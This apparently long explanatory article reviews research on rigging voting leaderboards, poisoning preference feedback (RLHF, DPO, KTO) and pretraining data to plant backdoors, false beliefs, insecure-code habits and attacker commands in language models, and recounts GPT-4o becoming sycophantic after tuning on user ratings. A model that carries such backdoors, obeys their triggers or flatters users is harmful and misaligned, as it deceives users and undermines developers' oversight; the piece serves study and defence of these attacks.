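Honest votes undid very little of the damage. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 votes from ordinary users, the target lost at most about one of the places it had gained. This is unsurprising, since the added votes enlarged the collection by only about 6 per cent. If the leaderboard counts all votes equally, regardless of age, halving the shift in the scores would take roughly another 1.7 million honest votes.

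### What the operators did

Both research teams warned Chatbot Arena in advance, in August and September 2024, and ran their rigging experiments offline. In a note published with the first study in January 2025, the operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often a user could vote and checks for suspicious voters, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

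Such measures aim to make rigging expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that without defences, an attacker's main expense would be about $440 to train the classifier. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare the classifier for each new one, at roughly $2.20 a prompt, so the 206,000 prompts needed to move the fifth-ranked model to first place would cost about $450,000. This defence would do less to stop a developer promoting its own model, because a developer can put a hidden statistical mark in its model's answers and recognise them without a classifier.

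Filtering individual votes worked less well. Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote for a model whose chance of winning, estimated from past results, was below 30 per cent. The attacker who rigged every battle still gained 6 or 7 places, compared with 9 or 10 under a much looser filter. A filter like this also discards honest votes for unexpected winners, which are needed to correct the leaderboard if its existing scores are wrong.

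### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody attacks it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated which votes had the most influence, removed them and refitted the scores. The fragility they report is certain because they checked it by refitting, but their search may miss other cases.

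In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each vote, one of the two had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such a result is very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model, so it has a large effect, as a confident mistake does in the spam filter. When a model has a 95 per cent chance of winning, a loss pulls on the scores 19 times as hard as a win.

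Changing the leader on other leaderboards took more removals, but often still few. It took removing 28 of 29,845 votes on Vision Arena, which tests models on images, and 61 of 24,469 on Search Arena. MT-bench was much more robust, and changing its leader took removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so its leader may have had a larger lead.

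Two votes would not be enough to take over every leaderboard. Huang and colleagues chose the votes with hindsight to do the most damage, and removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The two GPT-4 versions were also practically tied, whereas the fifth-placed model in the rigging study needed thousands of votes to reach the top. One precaution is to rank models by confidence intervals, so that models too close to separate share a place. Chatbot Arena's operators publish such a ranking, but Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model lost sole first place in that ranking after a small share of the votes was removed.

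## Can user feedback plant false beliefs or bad behaviour in a language model?

Some developers use chatbot users' ratings for preference tuning, so those ratings can change the model itself. In experiments, a few hundred dishonest ratings have made small models write insecure code and pick false statements in multiple-choice tests, but they have rarely made a model state a planted falsehood in answer to an open question.

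### Three ways to tune a model on preferences

The longest-established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a reward model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes it in four stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on sample conversations. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely.

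A penalty of strength *β* keeps the tuned model close to the starting model. If the starting model gives answer *y* probability *π*₀(*y*), and the answer's reward is *r*(*y*), the ideal tuned model gives *y* a probability proportional to *π*₀(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*). With *β* = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e² ≈ 7.4.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns this formula around. The reward must equal *β* log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and that term cancels when two answers are compared. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward, and the developer needs no reward model. For a record in which someone preferred answer A to answer B, the loss is −log *σ*(*h*), where *σ*(*h*) = 1/(1 + e^−*h*) and

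*h* = *β* log(*π*(A)/*π*₀(A)) − *β* log(*π*(B)/*π*₀(B)).

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. It minimises 1 − *σ*(*fβ*[log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) − *z*]), where *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and *z* measures how far the whole model has drifted from its starting point. A thumbs-up makes the answer more likely relative to that drift, and a thumbs-down makes it less likely.

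In RLHF, a poisoned comparison distorts the reward model and affects the language model only through the scores the reward model gives its new answers. Under DPO and KTO, the poisoned record acts on the language model directly. If a DPO-tuned model already favours the honest answer with *h* = 3, a correctly labelled record pushes on the parameters with a weight of about 0.05, and the same record with its label flipped pushes the other way with a weight of about 0.95. The two weights always add up to 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount in the simplified model that Yang and colleagues analysed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the same fact for defence by reducing the influence of records whose reversal would do the most damage.

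In some newer training methods, the developer scores answers with a fixed rule instead of human judgements. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that these methods have no preference records to poison.

### An attacker who can only prompt and vote

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can write prompts and rate the answers but cannot write the answers. To get a false statement into the training data, the attacker has to make the model produce it. The attacker therefore asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears.

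The attack works best when the model has an even chance of producing the false statement. If the model produces it with probability *p*, the attacker can upvote it in a share *p* of attempts. The effect of each upvote is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, since training can't raise the probability of an answer the model already gives every time. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half. Real models came fairly close to that, with GPT-5 giving the false statement in 43 per cent of attempts, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47 per cent and Zephyr-7B in 68 per cent.

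Hillel and colleagues then simulated the feedback log instead of voting on a live service. In the main experiments, they tuned Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 records, 10 per cent of them poisoned and the rest from a public preference dataset. They tried to plant facts about invented animals, false financial news, and a habit of writing code that doesn't check a website's security certificate.

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended, after |
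|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% | 51% or 65% | mostly absent |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | mostly absent |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for invented animals comes from a version of the attack that added the target question, such as "What is a Wag?", to the end of the prompt. General ability hardly changed, as measured by a short test of knowledge across many subjects.

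Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that guessed at random would pick the false one half the time. A rise from 5 to 51 per cent therefore means that the model lost its preference for the truth, but doesn't show that it came to favour the falsehood. The 65 and 80.7 per cent results are stronger evidence of a preference for the falsehood. The baseline of 34 per cent for financial news shows that this small model was unreliable on the subject before the attack.

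The open-ended tests are closer to what a chatbot's users would see. With 1,000 to 5,000 records, 10 to 40 per cent of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animals and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect more poisoned feedback to close the gap. That is possible, but one user of a popular chatbot could not come close to supplying 5,000 false votes that make up half of all feedback.

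Preference tuning can plant falsehoods much more effectively than the user's attack does. When the researchers gave the attacker direct access to the training data, so that the poisoned records could pair a plain question with the false answer, the model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice tests and stated it in 93 per cent of open-ended ones. The user's attack seems to be weaker because it relies on an artificial prompt. The model learns to favour the false statement when a prompt offers it as an option, but mostly doesn't state it in answer to an ordinary question.

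Insecure code may have crossed that gap because the model already knew how to write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer one familiar behaviour to another than to replace what it knows with something new. The coding attack may also have had an easier test. In the published examples, the poisoned prompt and the test prompt both ask for code that contacts the same financial website, so the 60 per cent figure may overstate how widely the habit applies.

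They also repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO. The false statement appeared in 11 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 5 per cent of open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the KTO result, but 11 per cent is far below KTO's 51 or 65 per cent and not much above the 5 per cent baseline. The open-ended figure is low under both methods.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) offers one reason why DPO may change what a model prefers more than what it writes. When 10 per cent of the DPO pairs taught a hostile opinion of AI in response to a trigger, the attack success rate was 30 per cent for a Pythia model and 7 per cent for a Qwen model, although both had learned to rate the attacker's answer above the honest one on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. DPO rewards only a change in the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the attacker's answer falls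 from a probability of 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent while the honest one falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the ratio shifts 25-fold towards the attacker's answer, but the model gives that answer less often than before. This could explain poor results in open-ended tests, but not the 11 per cent in a multiple-choice test, which measures preference directly.

### Whether later feedback would undo the change

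Hillel and colleagues describe the changes as persistent, but they didn't go on to train the poisoned model on honest feedback in any of their runs. They mixed honest and poisoned records in the same run, which tests whether honest records dilute the effect of the poisoned ones. With false financial news, 100 poisoned records among 10,000 honest ones still produced the false choice 73 per cent of the time, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the total.

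The likely reason is that the honest records were about other things. Feedback on a recipe or an essay is unrelated to the stock market, so it barely changes the planted association, just as honest mail doesn't correct a spam filter's weight for a word the mail doesn't contain. Honest feedback on the same question might have had a much larger effect, but the experiment didn't include much of it.

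*DPOison-VL* (2026) leaves the same question open. It poisoned 8 per cent of the preference pairs used to train a model that answers questions about images, and the attack still worked after five passes of DPO training. But all five passes used the same poisoned mixture, so this is like the case of the film whose false ratings stay at a fixed share of the total.

In a deployed chatbot, self-correction would depend on whether users notice the error. An upvoted falsehood attracts honest feedback, as false praise does in a bandit problem. Someone who knows that the stock market didn't fall 9 per cent may well press thumbs-down. But code that skips a certificate check runs normally, so a user who sees it work may press thumbs-up. In that case honest feedback would reinforce the damage, so insecure code, the attack that worked best in open-ended tests, may also be the one that ordinary users are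 least able to correct.

### Earlier attacks through annotators

The first research on poisoned preferences considered attacks by paid annotators. In Rando and Tramèr's study, the attacker writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to them and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker aims to create a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it.

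Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons, about 212 records, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at recognising the less harmful answer fell from 75 to 44 per cent, so it rated the more harmful answer higher in most comparisons. Without the trigger, its accuracy was unchanged.

Getting the backdoor into the language model was much harder and required poisoning about 5 per cent of the records, or roughly 2,100. Three per cent was enough if PPO ran for two passes instead of one, or if the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. These figures depend on the developer reusing the attacker's prompts during PPO. If the trigger never appears at that stage, the language model has little opportunity to learn the behaviour that the corrupted reward model would reward.

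When the backdoor did take hold, it worked on requests and topics absent from the poisoned data. Fine-tuning on the poisoned answers alone, without reinforcement learning, did not have this effect. RLHF therefore made the attack harder to carry out but also made a successful backdoor more general.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with DPO. In one attack, 3 per cent of the comparisons were poisoned by rewriting the preferred answers to mention a chosen name, such as Tesla or Trump, whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The attacker therefore controls the text of the answers, which a chatbot user can't do. Averaged over four names, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b.

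Larger models were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 32 billion. The increase also varied greatly between targets within a single model. Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla 6 points more often and Trump 86 points more often. Changing the loss function made a modest difference, and a version of DPO designed for noisy labels barely helped.

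Fu and colleagues fitted a curve in which the logarithm of the number of mentions rises linearly with the poison fraction. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, this implies that each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.7, if the logarithms are natural. Going from no poison to 0.1 per cent would then raise them by only about 17 per cent, from a very low starting level. The formula therefore doesn't really support the paper's conclusion that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model substantially.

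A backdoor can also respond to triggers that never appeared in the training data. The same researchers poisoned records whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left those marked 2022 or 2023 honest. The attack made answers less helpful for 2024 and 2025, and also for 2026 and 2027, which appeared nowhere in the training data. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for 2022 and 2023 and between 27 and 32 for every year from 2024 to 2027. This makes backdoors harder to test for, because a developer who searched the data for the exact triggers would not find all the inputs that set off the behaviour.

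### Why DPO has proved easier to poison

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked DPO with the same dataset and the same kind of trigger as Rando and Tramèr. When they flipped records at random, the attack needed about 4 to 5 per cent of them, much like the attack on PPO. The difference appeared when they instead trained a model on the clean data, found the comparisons on which it most strongly favoured the honest answer, and flipped those.

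GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five passes, the average was 3.42 when the selected 0.5 per cent of records were flipped, 2.26 when a random 0.5 per cent were flipped, and 3.43 when a random 4 per cent were flipped. Selecting the records therefore produced almost the same harmfulness with 212 poisoned records as random flipping did with about 1,700.

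The weights in the DPO loss help explain this, because they give a flipped record the most influence where the model is most confident of the honest answer, and DPO applies the resulting update directly to the language model. Rando and Tramèr tried a similar selection in RLHF, poisoning the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness, but it made the attack little more effective. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF protect it, because the attacker's labels shape the reward model but not the answers that the language model later writes.

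There may also be a simpler reason. DPO trains the model directly on the harmful answer every time the record comes up. Under PPO, the language model must generate a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request will rarely generate one, even if the reward model would score it highly.

Sanderson and colleagues' more recent comparison also suggests that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. Flipping 1.5 per cent of the DPO pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8 per cent, and flipping 2 per cent gave 100 per cent. Flipping 5 per cent of the pairs used to train a reward model had almost no effect after PPO. The DPO figures come from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the paper is inconsistent about which model produced the PPO figures, so model size could explain part of the difference. These attacks poisoned only the preference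 data, and an attacker who also poisons an earlier training stage can be more successful against both methods.

An attacker needs much more to make carefully chosen flips than to cast votes. Pathmanathan and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to the training data and a cleanly tuned copy of the model. An attacker could try to choose the records with a different, public model, but this would work only for some pairs of models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22 per cent of their top 0.5 per cent of records, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. Without a trigger, making a model harmful in general required poisoning 25 per cent of the data, even with careful selection.

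A theoretical result partly supports the opposite view. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analysed simplified models in which the attacker can add any comparisons. The number needed to control DPO has a lower bound of the form *c*(*D* − *s*)² − *n*, where *D* is the distance in parameters between the starting model and the attacker's target, *s* is a small tolerance, *n* is the number of existing comparisons, and *c* grows with how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. DPO therefore becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target moves further away.

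This result is consistent with the experiments. The bound falls as *n* rises, and once *n* exceeds the first term, the bound is negative and rules out nothing. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that real attackers often want a model very different from the starting one. However, a backdoor leaves most behaviour unchanged, so the model its attacker wants may be quite close to the original.

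### Choosing which labels to flip

Yang and colleagues developed two ways to search a fixed preference dataset for the smallest damaging set of flips. One represents the possible flips as points on a lattice and looks for a point close to the attacker's target. It aims for the fewest flips but is practical only for small datasets. The other is a greedy search that repeatedly picks the record whose flip has an effect closest to the required direction, then subtracts that effect, until it reaches a set limit.

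In a test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the lattice method and the greedy method each found the right seven labels to flip. The lattice method took about 0.7 seconds and the greedy method about a seventh of a millisecond. After retraining on the altered labels, the model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target.

The test favoured the attacker. Yang and colleagues chose seven labels in advance and set the target as the model that flipping them would produce, so a solution was certain to exist. Those seven were also 14 per cent of the 50 labels. The experiment shows that an attacker can find a suitable set of flips quickly when one exists, but not how often flips can produce a model that an attacker actually wants. Yang and colleagues also derived conditions under which no set of *K* flips can succeed. These depend on how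 strongly the flips push the model and how closely their directions agree, so a dataset whose comparisons push in many different directions is harder to attack.

### Misleading votes without an attacker

Feedback can also make a model behave badly when every vote is sincere. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began rolling back the update three days later.

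In a longer statement in early May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before its release, the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

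People voted honestly for answers they liked, but the errors in their votes all went in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out. The votes also couldn't correct the model, because flattery tends to earn a thumbs-up. The correction came from outside the feedback loop, when people complained publicly and OpenAI restored an earlier version.

OpenAI could roll back because it still had that version and the problem showed up within days across a huge number of conversations. A false claim about an obscure subject, or a security flaw in code that otherwise works, might go unnoticed through several updates. The developer would then have to discard months of legitimate improvements to return to a clean version. If the poisoned votes remained in the feedback log, the next round of tuning could plant the same behaviour again.

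## How many poisoned documents does it take to affect a large language model?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in language models of four sizes, using 250 poisoned documents each time. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. In later work, however, planting a more harmful behaviour took far more documents, and the success of at least one attack depended on the fraction of the training data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned documents.

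### 250 documents at every size

The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They trained each version three times, producing 72 models in total.

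Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of tokens that seem equally plausible at each point in a text. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

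The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

The threshold is probably below 250 poisoned documents. In Anthropic's published charts, the two largest models began to respond to the trigger after about 100 to 125, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The smallest model provides the clearest test of whether honest text dilutes the poison, because the researchers changed the amount of honest text without changing the model. It learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether it was trained on half the standard amount of text, the standard amount, or twice that amount.

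Writing 250 documents is easy, but getting them into a training collection is harder. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attacker who relied on web comments would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 into the collection. Anthropic argued that access had always been the attacker's main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

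### Switching languages and obeying harmful requests

Gibberish is a crude target, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned records the model was trained on, across poison fractions from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

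The attack needed more poisoned records in total when each batch held many of them. A model takes one gradient step per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. In one test they used batches made up entirely of poisoned records, and the backdoor became strong after four batches, or about 4,100 records. It took four batches whether Pythia had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training. The number needed therefore stayed constant as honest data grew, but it was far more than 250.

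Fine-tuning gave similar results with fewer poisoned records. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the same switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned records. The learning rate made a much bigger difference than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 records, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned records needed from 90 to 20.

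They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. For *k* poisoned records among *n*, they fitted the formula

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*).

The fitted formula implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 records raises the number of poisoned records needed by only three or four. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form means little, but any formula that fits must depend very weakly on *n*.

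### Clean training after the poison stops

Training on clean data after the poisoning weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested three versions of the backdoor, each of which initially worked nearly every time, and continued to pretrain Pythia on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly and at different speeds. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first, but it had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three versions to compare, so they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

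In the Llama experiment, mixing 100,000 clean records with the poisoned ones barely weakened the backdoor, but training on a similar number afterwards erased it almost completely. This is probably because poisoned records mixed throughout the data keep reinforcing the backdoor until training ends. That helps an attacker who poisons pretraining data, because nobody sorts crawled pages so that the poisoned ones come first.

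Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic safety training. They did run a small imitation of it by training Pythia to answer German questions in English, which cut the attack success rate to almost zero. That training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted could do the same only by luck.

### Why honest text may not dilute a backdoor

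If a share *q* of the training records that resemble a particular input contain the attacker's response, a model that can tell such inputs apart from others minimises its loss by giving that response a probability of *q*. When the attacker wants the model to answer an ordinary question falsely, every honest answer to that question in the training data lowers *q*. With 100 false answers and 9,900 honest ones, *q* is 1 per cent.

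Honest records don't contain a rare trigger, so *q* is 100 per cent whether the collection holds ten thousand records or ten billion. The poisoned records are a tiny fraction of the collection, but they are the only ones that show what follows the trigger.

The model still needs to see enough poisoned documents to learn the association. As with the made-up word in the spam filter, clean text without the trigger produces almost no gradient against the backdoor, so the updates from the poisoned documents add up even when millions of clean documents separate them.

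Training on clean text still changes the parameters that the trigger shares with ordinary inputs, which would explain why it slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia.

### An attack that depends on the fraction

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of attack, which has no trigger and aims to make a model generally fond of something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love the target and to answer ordinary requests briefly, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. A typical remaining record converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit. Models fine-tuned on these answers still became much more likely to name the target as their favourite, even when the teacher came from a different developer.

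In a test on Google's Gemma 3 with Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, a poisoned fraction of 40 per cent in both cases. The test was much narrower than Souly and colleagues' comparison, since it covered one target and only two dataset sizes.

The attack withstood 11 defences that filtered or rewrote the training data. In one, the researchers told a language model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, but the model still flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned records. Having a model paraphrase every answer was more effective. GPT-4.1 then chose Catholicism in 44 per cent of tests, compared with 64 per cent when the researchers deleted a random tenth of the data. When the target was Ronald Reagan, paraphrasing cut the figure for GPT-4.1 mini from 78 to 24 per cent, which substantially weakened the attack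 but did not eliminate it.

Every record in these datasets was poisoned, so after a filter removed the 6 per cent it caught, all the remaining records were still poisoned. An attacker who can supply a whole fine-tuning set also has far more power than one who adds 250 pages to a web crawl. The result matters most to developers who fine-tune on another model's output without controlling how that model produced it.

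### Does honest data oppose one attack and not the other?

The two results fit together if honest records counteract a broad change in behaviour but not a rare trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) supports this most directly. It reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor in Qwen3-4B, a model used as an agent, by fine-tuning it on 25 to 3,181 poisoned records mixed with 795 to 3,181 honest ones. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned records, even when they made up almost half the data, and it became common from about 1,000. How often it took hold showed no steady trend with the fraction of poisoned records.

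The honest records reduced misbehaviour only on prompts without the trigger. When there were at least as many honest records as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2 per cent of ordinary prompts. This helped the attacker, since a model that misbehaved all the time would soon attract attention.

Evidence on general damage is harder to interpret. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained language models on text with random corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poison fraction and *C* and *a* are fitted constants.

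Their theory assumes a smooth loss with a well-curved minimum. Poison then moves the parameters by an amount proportional to the poisoned fraction *ε*, much as in the influence estimate for a single record. Because the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, a small move raises it in proportion to the square of the distance, so doubling *ε* should quadruple the damage. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, which they suggest is due to rare, extreme examples in language data.

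Although the law is written in terms of the poisoned fraction, *ε*, the experiment doesn't show whether the fraction or the count of poisoned documents caused the damage. Each poisoned model was trained on the same amount of text as the clean model it was compared with, so the count rose along with the fraction. The fitted values also drifted as training went on, so the fraction alone doesn't determine the harm.

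Graf and colleagues' results go against the simplest version of the explanation, that only the fraction of poison matters. Their poison had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When it made up 0.001 per cent of tokens, preference for the favoured company rose by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same fraction meant more poison for larger models. The pattern is clearer when comparing models trained on similar amounts of poison.

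| Poisoned tokens | 65 million parameters | 709 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | +9.5 points (0.01% poison) | +11.1 points (0.001% poison) |
| About 3 million | +18.6 points (0.1% poison) | +17.6 points (0.01% poison) |

In each row, the poisoned fraction differs tenfold but the shift hardly changes, so the number of poisoned documents predicts these results better than the fraction does. Model size also differs, and part of the similarity could come from larger models learning faster.

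A better dividing line may be whether honest records cover the same inputs. Few web pages compare Citroën with Renault, so little honest data counteracts a planted preference between them, and the two names work rather like a trigger. The same reasoning fits the false financial news planted through user feedback, where the honest feedback was about other things and the number of poisoned records also mattered more than their share. Phantom Transfer is at the other extreme, because it works through the style of answers to all sorts of requests, and every honest answer is evidence about style.

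Even for Phantom Transfer, the evidence that clean records counteract poisoned ones is indirect. Draganov and colleagues found that the attack worked better when they filled out the dataset with weakly poisoned answers to narrow questions than with clean answers. That could mean the clean answers weakened the attack, or that the weakly poisoned ones added to it. The researchers also built a version in which mentions of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism, but they used a single mixture of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean records, which can't show whether the number of poisoned records matters or their fraction of the dataset. Testing the explanation would require planting the same preference with and without a trigger while varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately.

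The distinction matters for medical misinformation. One of Graf and colleagues' company pairs was Pfizer and Moderna, and the poisoned text included slanted medical claims, such as that Pfizer's vaccine protected better against new variants. The published shifts average this pair with the car and aircraft pairs, and they measure which company's name the model assigned a higher probability in a sentence, not whether it would give a patient bad advice. If the number of poisoned documents needed depends on how much honest text opposes them, false claims about a rare disease should take fewer documents than false claims about a common one, because fewer honest pages contradict them.

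### Are larger models easier to poison?

Larger models usually need fewer examples to learn something, and this seems to apply to poisoned examples too. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 records, of which at most 100 (2 per cent) were poisoned. The poisoned records trained models to comply with harmful requests, to be hostile to Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

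Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. The evidence was only suggestive for the insecure code, the only backdoor of the three, and Gemma 2 probably showed the opposite trend. Every model received the same mixtures, so differences in the amount of honest data can't explain the pattern. Bowen and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, and they left open whether full fine-tuning would give the same result.

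They also tested OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for bias against Biden, although each dataset contained no more than 100 biased answers. This attack had no trigger either, but the honest records were passages from books, which did little to train the models toward favorable answers about Biden.

Draganov and colleagues saw a similar trend with model size when they tried to make Gemma 3 models express admiration for 30 different public figures. The attack worked for more of the figures at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion or 4 billion. The trend did not hold in the preference-tuning tests described earlier, where a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was easier to poison than one with 32 billion.

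Faster learning in larger models could help explain why the number of poisoned documents needed in Souly and colleagues' study stayed level as the training text grew, since it would offset any dilution. But the smallest model's results suggest that dilution had little effect, at least over a fourfold range of text. The leading commercial models are far larger than the largest model tested, which had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic noted that it was unclear whether the pattern would continue at greater scale.

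### Harmful commands needed far more than 250 documents

The most demanding pretraining test so far is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a company's name in a file path made an agent run an attacker's command. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned. After the later clean training, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 per cent of prompts, compared with 52 per cent for the middle model and 13 per cent for the smallest. On a single attempt, the rates were 51, 11 and 0.7 per cent. Since the data were the same, the difference comes from the size of the model.

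But 0.1 per cent of that text was roughly 500,000 documents, about 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues also tried far fewer documents. The table shows the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, after all the later training.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
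| 250 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | at most 0.1% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, and the largest model's run with 2,500, used a rare string as the trigger. This trigger worked much less well than the file path used in the main experiment. The larger models also trained on more text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller fraction of their training data.

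At 50,000 documents, the success rate was 20.8 per cent for the middle model and 0.8 per cent for the largest. The middle model also had a higher poison fraction, but this is only weak evidence that the fraction matters, because each figure comes from a single training run. In the main experiment, three runs of the middle model with the rare string gave rates from 0.3 to 9.4 per cent under identical conditions, so chance could explain much of the gap. The failure at 250 documents is more convincing because it occurred in all five combinations of model and trigger that the researchers tried.

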